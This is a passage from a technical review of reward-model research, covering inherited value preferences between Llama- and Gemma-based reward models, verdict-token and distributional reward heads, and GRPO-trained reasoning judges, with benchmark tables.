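| Meaningless fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | 0.000000003 |

Without weights, the fragment looks like the bigger difference, but with them it practically disappears. Weighting by only one model's probability would also suppress junk, but the ranking would depend on which model the researchers treated as the original. When the weight is the average of the two models' probabilities, swapping the models just reverses the ranking.

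To test the weighted log-ratio, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition", and then compared it with the original model. The weighted log-ratio ranked all ten words at the top. Three of the seven alternative measures also did, but only one of those matched it when the prompt format differed from the one used in training. The test was easy because the fine-tuning had completely changed the model's answers.

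For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B, with a score of 0.50. The lowest scores were −0.51 for the asterisks that mark bold type and −0.39 for "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The gap between the two words generally grew with model size, but this may be because larger models are more certain of their answer, not because they hold stronger values. If a model gives nearly all its probability to "Love", its probability for "Freedom" becomes very small and the log-ratio very large. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, "Freedom" scored 1.29, which is possible only if Llama is at least ten times as likely as Gemma to give that answer.

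Since the conversion usually removes the layer that computes these probabilities, any inherited preference must come through the hidden states. The paper doesn't identify where in the network this happens.

### Training on identical preferences

In the controlled experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B as reward models. Every run used a Bradley–Terry loss, LoRA adapters of rank 32, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 16 pairs and two epochs. One run per model used about 77,000 preferences from Skywork. The others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 preferences from Unified Feedback, a separate collection. They saved the Skywork models every 1,000 updates and repeated the token search on each checkpoint.

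The gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed through the fourth, and then stayed about the same until training ended at update 9,578. By update 4,000 the models had seen about 64,000 pairs, so the gap stopped closing before the end of the first epoch. The two models moved toward each other. The Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy".

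The source of the preferences had little effect on the final gap between Llama and Gemma, but the number of pairs mattered. The researchers conclude that it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap, though this figure depends on their setup. They trained for two epochs with a fixed batch size, so larger datasets also meant longer training, with about 1,600 updates for 13,000 pairs and about 13,000 updates for 106,000 pairs. They also used a low learning rate. For the authority experiment, they trained LoRA adapters at a rate 20 times higher. Full fine-tuning or a higher rate might remove the gap with fewer pairs, and running several random seeds would show how much the gap varies by chance.

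Even 100,000 pairs don't always close the gap. A large gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs between two public reward models whose training also preserved the starting model's ability to write text. In an exploratory comparison, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the same training as the Llama and Gemma models. Its reward model favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and still differed from the others after 106,000 pairs. On the Skywork data, the gap seemed to widen during training.

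### What one-word answers can miss

Reward models learn from full answers, so a single token is an unusual input, and some of the top-ranked tokens are strange. After training on the Skywork data, the Qwen-based model gave its highest score to "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word common in software licenses. Median ranks over many words are less affected by such tokens than the top of the list is, but they still measure scores for words rather than answers.

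*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), by a co-author of the Llama and Gemma study, compared reward models' scores for standard American English and African American English. Words found only in the African American dialect scored higher in isolation than words found only in the standard one. In complete reasoning problems, however, the dialect often lowered the score, depending on the task and the model. A preference for single words may therefore not predict a preference for whole answers. Christian and colleagues did find similar patterns in 2025 with answers of several tokens, but an optimization method had built those answers token by token to get extreme scores, so they were not ordinary prose.

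Another problem is that Gemma and Llama split some words into different tokens, so the researchers could compare next-token probabilities only for tokens in both vocabularies. The tokens that most distinguish Llama from Gemma include "Har", "Lib" and "Wis", which are probably the beginnings of "Harmony", "Liberty" and "Wisdom". If so, the comparison assigns some of Llama's probability for "Harmony", a communion word, to a meaningless fragment. Comparing the probabilities of whole words, by multiplying those of their tokens, would avoid this.

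The controlled runs also cover only models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and one pair of values, agency and communion. Two models that converge on these could still differ on other values, and removing several differences at once might take more data.

### Why pairwise accuracy misses the difference

Benchmark designers choose pairs in which one answer is clearly better, which excludes most pairs that differ only in values. Suppose two reward models score quality equally well, but one adds 0.5 to answers that stress independence and the other adds 0.5 to answers that stress relationships. If the better answer in every benchmark pair leads by 2 points on quality, neither bonus changes the order and both models score 100%. Given two equally good answers, one of each kind, the models rank them in opposite orders. In best-of-N sampling, where several candidates may be about equally good, the bonus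 could often decide which answer the user sees.

The Ties section of RewardBench 2 comes closest to detecting this, but its questions aren't about values. A similar set of questions about values could measure the effect directly.

Results on subjective preferences also suggest that standard benchmarks don't fully measure how well reward models judge. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models that scored from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2. On a test of subjective preferences, they all scored between 60.0% and 68.7%, and two models 12.8 points apart on RewardBench 2 scored almost the same.

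The models on a leaderboard may not vary much, either. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a starting model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Models with a common origin could inherit the same preference, and comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal it.

### Evidence from other biases and from policies

The closest thing to a replication is *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which studied different biases. It compared two 8-billion-parameter reward models that Skywork trained with the same pipeline, one from Llama 3.1 and one from Qwen3. The study added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model had gotten right. The Llama-based model then favored the user's wrong answer 31% of the time, and the Qwen-based one 24%. A third reward model, which the Allen Institute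 for AI also built from Llama 3.1 8B, did so 58% of the time, so the developer's training mattered more for this bias than the starting model.

Fein and colleagues' results on confidence look more like inheritance from the base model. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether a reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question. The correlation was 0.35 and 0.27 for the two Llama-based models but 0.18 for the Qwen-based one.

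In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained policies rather than reward models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets, with both DPO and PPO, and tested how each model balanced honesty and kindness when commenting on, say, a bad cake. As in the reward model experiment, the largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the models didn't converge. However, Qwen put more weight on being informative and generally less on being kind, which is hard to reconcile with the strong communion preference of the Qwen-based reward model. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a ranking of words doesn't capture a general trait of a model family.

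Training data that targets a preference directly may be more effective than general preference data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers from Democrats and Republicans in varying proportions to give them different political leanings. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the leaning from every copy. DPO on a balanced mixture left most of it in place, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of answers from the other party to lose it. The experiment used policies with deliberately induced leanings, but DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as most reward models. A natural next experiment would be to train the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models on pairs that explicitly balance agency and communion, and see whether the gap closes with fewer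 than 100,000 pairs.

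## Same model and data, different output: a score, a distribution or a written verdict

Comparisons of starting models keep the form of the output fixed, usually as a single score from a linear head. Other experiments use the same starting model and preference data but vary the form of the converted model's output. If nothing else changes, any difference in accuracy should come from that form.

### A verdict token as a reward

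The simplest generative reward model takes an instruction, a request and two answers as input, then outputs one token, "A" or "B", to indicate the better answer. Training is ordinary next-token prediction on the correct letter, so converting the language model into a reward model adds no new weights.

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, turn this verdict into a reward by comparing each answer y with a reference answer, once with y first and once with y second:

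r(x, y) = ½ [P(A | y first) + P(B | y second)]

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.80 in the first order and "B" a probability of 0.60 in the second, the reward is 0.70. The reference answer counts as 0.5. For a preference pair, the reference is the other answer. For a longer list, the researchers pick one answer at random. In reinforcement learning, they use the answer the policy produces when it always picks the most likely token, so the reward measures improvement over what the policy would normally write.

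Averaging log-odds handles position bias better than averaging probabilities. Suppose the model's real preference for y is 1 in log-odds and it has a bias of 2 toward the letter A. It gives y a probability of σ(3) = 0.95 when y is labelled A and σ(−1) = 0.27 when y is labelled B. These average 0.61, while an unbiased model would give σ(1) = 0.73. When probabilities are averaged, a constant bias can't make the worse answer score higher, but it shrinks the gaps between rewards.

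The training loss is closely related to Bradley–Terry. If Z_A and Z_B are the model's raw outputs for the two letters and d is their difference, the probability of "A" is σ(d). In a scoring-head model, d is the difference between two scores computed separately, whereas here the network computes it after reading both answers. Wang and colleagues also use label smoothing, which trains the model toward a 90% probability for the correct letter instead of 100%. With a smoothing factor ε of 0.1, the loss for a pair whose correct letter is "A" becomes

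L = −log σ(d) + εd

The extra term penalizes large gaps, so this loss is lowest when σ(d) = 1 − ε, or d = 2.2, while the unsmoothed loss keeps falling as d grows.

### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

Wang and colleagues trained scoring-head and verdict-token versions of two Llama models on 400,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, for one epoch at the same learning rate and batch size. They tested the models on 1,000 other pairs from that collection and on two datasets from outside it, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

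| Starting model | Output | Unified Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Scoring head | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Verdict token | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Verdict token, full GRAM training | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Scoring head | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Verdict token | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
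| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Verdict token, full GRAM training | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

The scoring head did better on the familiar data, Unified Feedback, by 2.5 and 3.0 points, while the verdict token did better on RewardBench by 5.9 and 6.0 points. The scoring head's advantage is less certain than the verdict token's because each Unified Feedback score has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Wang and colleagues emphasize an 11-point gain, from 74.1 to 85.1, but only 5.9 of those points come from changing the output. The full method also adds label smoothing and an earlier training stage, in which the model learns to write both answers of each pair without seeing which one people preferred. The scoring head was trained without this stage. In a separate test, leaving this stage out lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points. The full training also reduces the number of labels a new task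 needs. With 3,000 pairs of summaries, the GRAM model reached 75.6% accuracy on summarization, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on 92,000 pairs.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the verdict version generalizes better because its training task is harder. They argue that a strong language model can easily overfit when it only has to map one answer to a number, and that putting an instruction and two answers in one sequence makes the examples more varied. They didn't test this explanation separately, and two other differences could produce the same result. The verdict model processes both answers together, so it can compare them where they differ. This may help especially on RewardBench, where the worse answer may contain just one bug or wrong fact. The scoring head also starts from random weights, while the verdict model uses an output layer that already fits the rest of the network.

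### Protecting the starting model's representations

An earlier study, *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), starts from the finding that a randomly initialized head can distort the features a network learned in pretraining. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the hidden state of the better answer in the direction of the head's weight vector w. At the start of training w is random, so the push changes the network's features in a direction unrelated to quality.

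Their remedy, hidden-state regularization, keeps the language-modeling head alongside the new scoring head. Both read the same hidden states, and the training loss combines their two tasks:

L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_text

L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss. In the version that worked best, L_text = −log σ(β log π(y_better|x)), where π is the probability that the language-modeling head gives the better answer. The researchers set β to 0.1 and α to 0.01, or 0.001 when the scoring head was linear. If the better answer has a log-probability of −100, L_text is about 10, which adds 0.1 to the total loss when α is 0.01. For comparison, the reward loss adds about 0.69 for a tied pair. L_text stays low only if the hidden states remain useful for writing text.

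The table shows results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B. The Unified Feedback test set is similar to the training data, and the MT-Bench set contains human preferences between answers to MT-Bench questions.

| Training pairs | Training method | Unified Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Head only, network frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary scoring head | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
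| 8,000 | With text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Head only, network frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary scoring head | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Head only, network frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary scoring head | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training improved accuracy on familiar data but left accuracy on HHH-Alignment 3.7 points below the frozen network's, as would be expected if training had distorted the features. More data reversed that loss. Adding the text loss helped at every dataset size, and at 400,000 pairs it added 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment but only 1.1 on familiar data. It also makes reward models less dependent on large datasets. When Yang and colleagues cut the training data from 400,000 pairs to 40,000, the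 RewardBench score of an ordinary Mistral 7B reward model fell from 76.3 to 68.2. With the text loss and a linear head, the score fell only from 79.5 to 78.3.

Wang and colleagues included this method in their comparison, with mixed results. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the scoring head's RewardBench score from 74.1 to 77.4, closing more than half of the gap to the verdict model, even though the head still scored one answer at a time. This suggests that part of the verdict model's advantage comes from better-preserved features. With the 3-billion-parameter model, however, the score fell from 72.8 to 71.2.

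The Llama scoring head in the GRAM experiment scored 80.7 in RewardBench's Chat category. Yang and colleagues' ordinary head on the older Mistral 7B, trained on the same number of pairs from the same collection, scored 96.6. The Llama head did much better in Chat Hard (73.5 to 52.4), and the two studies used different training settings. But Chat is the easiest category, and better settings might have narrowed the verdict model's lead there.

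Protecting the starting model's features may also preserve traits that developers want to remove, such as the values that differ between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models.

### Scores, critiques and verdicts in multimodal models

Results were less favorable for generative reward models in a comparison using models that process images as well as text. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained several types of reward model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 200,000 preference pairs. One had a scoring head. Another wrote a critique of the answer, which a scoring head then turned into a number. A third read two answers and wrote "1" or "2". The models were tested on two multimodal benchmarks. The last two columns below split the second benchmark into its safety category and the average of its other six categories.

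| Type | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Safety | Other six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring head | 75.6 | 64.5 | 42.9 | 68.1 |
| Critique, then scoring head | 62.8 | 63.9 | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| Short verdict, before training | 53.1 | 64.4 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| Short verdict, after training | 73.1 | 69.3 | 75.3 | 68.3 |

The scoring head scored higher than the trained verdict model on VL-RewardBench. It scored 4.8 points lower on Multimodal RewardBench, but the whole gap came from safety, and the two were nearly equal on everything else. A judge that reasoned at length and was trained further with reinforcement learning scored 82.2 on Multimodal RewardBench and 71.4 on VL-RewardBench, but its lead didn't carry over to policy training.

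The safety column helps reconcile these results with GRAM. The starting model could already judge safety fairly well when prompted, and the verdict model kept nearly all of that ability through training, but the scoring head did not. Zhang and colleagues think the main cause is missing training data, and their other experiments support this. When they trained a scoring head on text preferences from Tulu 3, it scored 94.7 on safety. A scoring head can therefore learn to judge safety if the data covers it, while a verdict model can use the starting model's existing ability. That would also give verdict models an advantage on unfamiliar test sets.

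The critique model did worst of the three trained types on both benchmarks. The quality of the critique its head receives limits how well the head can score, and GPT-4o wrote the critiques used to train the model. The original version of this method used human-annotated critiques and scored 67.1 on Multimodal RewardBench, 3.2 points higher than this version.

### How deep the scoring head should be

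Zhang and colleagues also varied the head. A head with several layers can compute a nonlinear function of the hidden state if it has an activation function between the layers. They tried tanh and SiLU, which multiplies its input by the logistic function of that input.

| Layers | Activation | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| 2 | None | 71.7 | 90.0 |
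| 2 | Tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

The head in the second row has two layers without an activation function between them, so it still computes a linear function and can't express any scoring rule that a single layer can't. Its higher scores, by 0.5 and 2.9 points, must come from how training went or from chance. The two-layer SiLU head beat the single layer by 5.3 and 5.8 points, which is harder to explain that way. But as more layers are added, accuracy falls twice and then rises, which looks more like noise than an effect of depth. Zhang and colleagues write that the single linear layer gives the worst results, although the four-layer head scored lower on VL-RewardBench.

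Yang and colleagues found the opposite on text. With the text loss and 400,000 training pairs, their Mistral reward model scored 79.5 on RewardBench with a linear head and 77.6 with a two-layer one. They weighted the text loss differently in each case, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives little reason to expect a two-layer head to be better in general.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

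Suppose four people rate one answer 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another 4, 4, 4 and 0. Both answers average 3, so a head trained to predict a single rating would ideally give them the same score. A head that predicts a distribution can also represent that one in four people strongly dislikes the second answer.

To rank the answers, a developer has to reduce each distribution to one number. The means are tied. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean gives 3.0 and 2.3, so the first answer wins. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) proposes a different rule for reinforcement learning, the average of −e^(−λr) over the rewards r in the distribution, which penalizes low rewards heavily. With λ = 1, the answers get −0.05 and −0.26, so the first wins again.

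Dorka's model describes the distribution by its quantiles. For each attribute, such as helpfulness, linear layers on a frozen Llama 3 8B predict the values below which fixed shares of the ratings should fall. For quantile τ, a prediction q and a rating a, the loss is τ(a − q) if the rating is higher and (1 − τ)(q − a) if it is lower. At τ = 0.9, the loss for a prediction that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount, so training moves the prediction to a value with about 90% of ratings below it. A second small network uses the prompt to set each attribute's weight. The final reward is the mean of the weighted quantiles. On RewardBench this model scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a model of the same size that predicts a single value per attribute.

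*Diffusion Reward Models* describes a head that doesn't commit to a fixed set of quantiles or any other shape. Training adds random noise to a vector of ratings r₀:

r_t = √ā_t · r₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

Here ε is the noise, and ā_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t increases. A small network learns to predict ε from the noisy ratings, the step and the answer's last hidden state. To score an answer, the small network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which produces one plausible set of ratings on 19 attributes. It does this from 32 random starting points, and the reward is the average over all samples and attributes. The small network has 12 million parameters and sits on a frozen network with 7.5 billion.

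A variant for preference pairs, which has no ratings to learn from, uses artificial targets one point apart, centered on zero, and adds a Bradley–Terry loss. It averaged 65.8 over the benchmarks below, nearly the same as the 66.2 of the version trained on ratings.

### Whether the distribution improves the ranking

The researchers compared their head with ArmoRM and a quantile model. They describe the data and starting model as matched. FsfairX is the finished reward model whose network they froze, and the last column shows it with its original scoring head. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

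| Benchmark | ArmoRM, one value per attribute | Quantiles | Diffusion | FsfairX, original head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 66.5 | 70.7 | 65.6 | 62.9 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, preference | 60.6 | 57.2 | 62.5 | 63.1 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | 61.4 | 60.3 | 63.8 | 61.1 |
| RMB | 64.6 | 61.1 | 78.0 | 70.2 |
| RM-Bench | 67.7 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| JudgeBench | 53.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
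| Average | 62.3 | 64.1 | 66.2 | 64.3 |

The models are less closely matched than they sound. The quantile model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, is based on Llama 3.1, judging by its name, while FsfairX is based on Llama 3. The original FsfairX head already averages 64.3. Replacing it with the diffusion head adds 1.9 points, about half of the diffusion head's 3.9-point lead over ArmoRM.

The ranking also depends on RMB. Without it, the quantile model averages 64.7, the diffusion model 63.9, FsfairX 63.1 and ArmoRM 61.9. The diffusion model's RMB score of 78.0 covers only pairwise comparisons, and the researchers took most of the other models' scores from an earlier publication. If those scores also include RMB's harder best-of-N tasks, the diffusion model's comparable score would be about 70.4, and its overall average would drop to about 65.0.

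On RewardBench 2, the diffusion model trails ArmoRM even though its developers used that benchmark to choose its settings. Its score depends heavily on those settings. Removing the noise in 50 steps instead of ten lowered the score from 65.6 to 51.3, although smaller steps should follow the learned process more closely. Sampling also amplifies the answer's influence on the predicted noise by a factor of seven. Without this amplification, the samples come from the distribution the network learned, and the score was 57.6. The samples that rank answers best therefore come from a distorted version of that distribution.

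All these benchmark scores use only the mean of the distribution. Any advantage in the table must therefore come from a better estimate of the mean, which a larger head could provide on its own. The study doesn't test this, because it doesn't include an ordinary scoring head with 12 million parameters.

The distributions carry some information about disagreement. Where human ratings for an answer's helpfulness differed by at most one point, 37.6% of the predicted distributions had separate peaks, which is high for answers on which people nearly agreed. The share rose to 63.2% where an answer had received both low and high ratings. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved best-of-N selection by less than 0.4 points in every test. Skipping the 30% of RMB cases with the least certain predictions raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points. An ordinary reward model can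 also skip pairs whose scores are close, but the researchers didn't measure how much that would help.

### Differences in compute, prompts and training text

The output forms also differ in speed. In a test on RewardBench 2 examples, FsfairX took 39 milliseconds per answer, the quantile model 48 and the diffusion model 64. Drawing 32 samples took barely longer than drawing one, because the head processes them in parallel.

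Verdict models need more computation than scoring heads when there are many answers to rank. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens and each answer has 300. Scoring 32 answers separately takes 32 passes over 500 tokens, or 16,000 tokens. Comparing one answer with each of the other 31, in both orders, takes 62 passes over 800 tokens, or 49,600 tokens, before counting the instruction. Wang and colleagues' verdict model therefore used more computation per decision than the scoring head, and it could also read the competing answer directly. They didn't train a scoring head that reads both answers, so their results can't separate the benefit of comparison from the benefit of keeping the language-modeling head.

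The prompts also differ, because a verdict model's prompt describes what makes an answer better, while a scoring head has to infer this from the preference pairs. In the multimodal study, the models that wrote critiques or reasoning were also trained on text written by GPT-4o, and the scoring head was not. The diffusion researchers didn't measure random variation between training runs. They repeated only the sampling, using ten random seeds on one trained model, and got an average of 65.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

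## Training a judge to reason before its verdict

A judge that answers with a single letter has to decide in one step. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can check a calculation, count words or compare the answers point by point. Preference pairs show which answer is better but not why, so developers can train the judge on reasoning written by a stronger model, or let it write its own and reward the attempts that end in the right verdict.

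### How a GRPO update works for a judge

Many recent reasoning judges use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task with one another. The judge itself is now the policy, and the preference label supplies the reward. One training step works as follows:

1. The judge receives a prompt with two answers, one of which has the label "better".
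2. It samples a group of judgments, often eight. Each consists of a reasoning trace (the text before the verdict) and a verdict.
3. A program gives each judgment a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Many developers also reward the correct format.
4. The algorithm turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + η), where μ and σ are the group's mean reward and standard deviation. The tiny constant η prevents division by zero.
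5. The update makes judgments with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

Suppose three of the eight verdicts are correct. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero.

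| Correct verdicts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct judgment | Advantage of a wrong judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | No difference to learn from | No difference to learn from |

A rare success therefore gets a strong push, while a pair that the judge always gets right or always gets wrong has no effect. The algorithm also limits the size of each update. It maximizes the average over the group of

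min[ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ]

minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Here ρᵢ is the judgment's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model sampled it. If ε is 0.5, a correct judgment gains nothing further once it has become 1.5 times as probable.

Every token in a judgment gets the same advantage. If one of the three correct judgments praised the better answer for its bullet points, when it was actually better because its calculation was correct, the update would reinforce that reason as much as a sound one.

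### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces raises the probability of each token in those traces. It can teach the judge a way of reasoning that it would rarely have sampled otherwise. However, it provides no examples of reasoning that went wrong, and it requires a stronger model. GRPO needs only the labels and learns from the judge's own failures, but it can't reinforce reasoning that the judge never produces.

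In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) combined the two. They fine-tuned each starting model on 707 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with GRPO on about 9,800 preference pairs, mostly from HelpSteer2. The table shows overall RewardBench scores.

| Judge | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted for a verdict only | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Prompted to reason first | 58.8 | 77.5 |
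| Fine-tuned on the 707 traces | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained with GRPO | 84.1 | 85.3 |
| Scoring head trained on the same preferences | 83.9 | 77.3 |

Asking the untrained models to reason did not improve Qwen's score and lowered Llama's by 10 points, but the full training raised each model well above its better prompted baseline. GRPO without the 707 traces brought Llama to 80.8, so copying the traces' reasoning accounts for 3.3 points of its final score. Huang and colleagues chose the reward weights using RewardBench scores, which probably inflates the results a little. For Llama, an ordinary scoring head was almost as accurate as the reasoning judge.

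In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the two kinds of training separately. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 100,000 judgments by GPT-4. Their GRPO reward depends mostly on ranking the two answers correctly, with smaller bonuses for matching GPT-4's scores. The table shows how often each judge agreed with GPT-4 on new examples and with people on PandaLM, a separate test set.

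| Training | GPT-4 labels, 3B | GPT-4 labels, 7B | Human labels, 3B | Human labels, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 76.9 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.6 | 82.0 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| GRPO | 83.7 | 83.7 | 77.7 | 78.3 |

The methods were nearly equal on examples like the training data, but GRPO did better by 4.7 to 7.1 points on the human labels. Part of that advantage may come from reasoning before scoring. In the one example the paper prints, the GRPO judge reasons first, while the fine-tuned judge gives its scores and then explains them. Longer reasoning didn't help. When the researchers added a bonus for traces of more than 120 tokens, agreement with people stayed at 78.3% and the F1 score, which averages performance over wins, losses and ties, fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

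### What reasoning adds without further training

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can switch on and off, so researchers can change the amount of reasoning without changing the weights. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three model sizes on RewardBench. They used the same prompt in both modes and showed each pair of responses in both orders. The averages below weight the four categories equally.

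| Model | Average, thinking off | Average, thinking on | Gain in Chat | Gain in Chat Hard | Gain in Safety | Gain in Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.9 | 62.0 | 19.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 0.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1 | 89.7 | 1.0 | 18.7 | 3.5 | 19.0 |

Thinking added about 10 points at every model size, mostly in the Reasoning category, where the judge can work through the code or the math. It improved Safety scores little. Written grading criteria helped the 4-billion-parameter model far more there, raising its score from 84.2 to 95.3. The smallest model stayed below 50% in Chat Hard and Safety even with thinking on.

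Thinking also took less computation than other ways of improving the prompted judge. For Qwen3-4B, it took 1.8 times the computation of the plain prompt, compared with 8.2 times for including seven worked examples, which added 4.5 points, and three times for combining several judgments, which added 0.9.

These gains contrast with the *Think-J* results, in which asking the model to reason didn't help. Thinking mode probably helped here because Qwen had already trained the Qwen3 models to reason at length, mainly for other tasks. The gains show how much that earlier training can help a judge at inference, without any training on judgments.

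The gain also depends on the benchmark. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested later versions of Qwen3-4B, which come as separate thinking and non-thinking models. The thinking version scored 2.5 points higher on pairs from RewardBench 2 and 1.1 points higher on the human preferences in Preference Proxy Evaluations. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written reasons, it scored 72.5, slightly below the non-thinking version's 72.8. Both versions explained their verdicts, so the comparison is between long reasoning and a short explanation. Checking facts probably helps less when the label depends on taste.

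### Solving the problem while judging it

A judge may know how to solve a problem and still not use that ability. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, named this the solve-to-judge gap and defined it as

P(j = 0 | s = 1)

where s = 1 means that the model solves a problem correctly when asked to, and j = 0 means that it picks the wrong answer when judging a pair of answers to the same problem. A judge that guessed would have a gap of 50%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average gap of 37.3% on three sets of math, science and general knowledge questions, so its judging was not far above chance even on problems it could solve.

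In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. The untrained model solved this problem correctly, but as a judge it praised a solution that reached 4 by halving the x-coordinate instead of doubling it, and criticized the one that reached 10. When the researchers put the correct solution in the prompt, the judging accuracy of every model they tested rose to about 95%. Most of these errors therefore come from judging without the correct solution.

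The S2J method has the judge write its own solution before it discusses the two answers. A correct verdict earns a reward of 0.5, and a correct solution earns another 0.5. For tasks with no correct solution, such as creative writing, a separate reward model from Skywork scores the judge's own answer and the two candidates. The judge gets the solution reward if Skywork's model ranks the candidates correctly and the judge's score is closer to the better candidate's than to the worse one's. Training used a variant of GRPO on 20,000 pairs.

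| Reward | Solve-to-judge gap | Accuracy on checkable answers | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.3% | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| Verdict only | 30.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The gap fell by 16.2 percentage points, a relative reduction of 43%. Rewarding the verdict alone accounted for 6.9 of those points, and adding the solution reward accounted for the other 9.3. Practice at solving isn't enough by itself, since the judge got worse when the reward didn't depend on its verdict.

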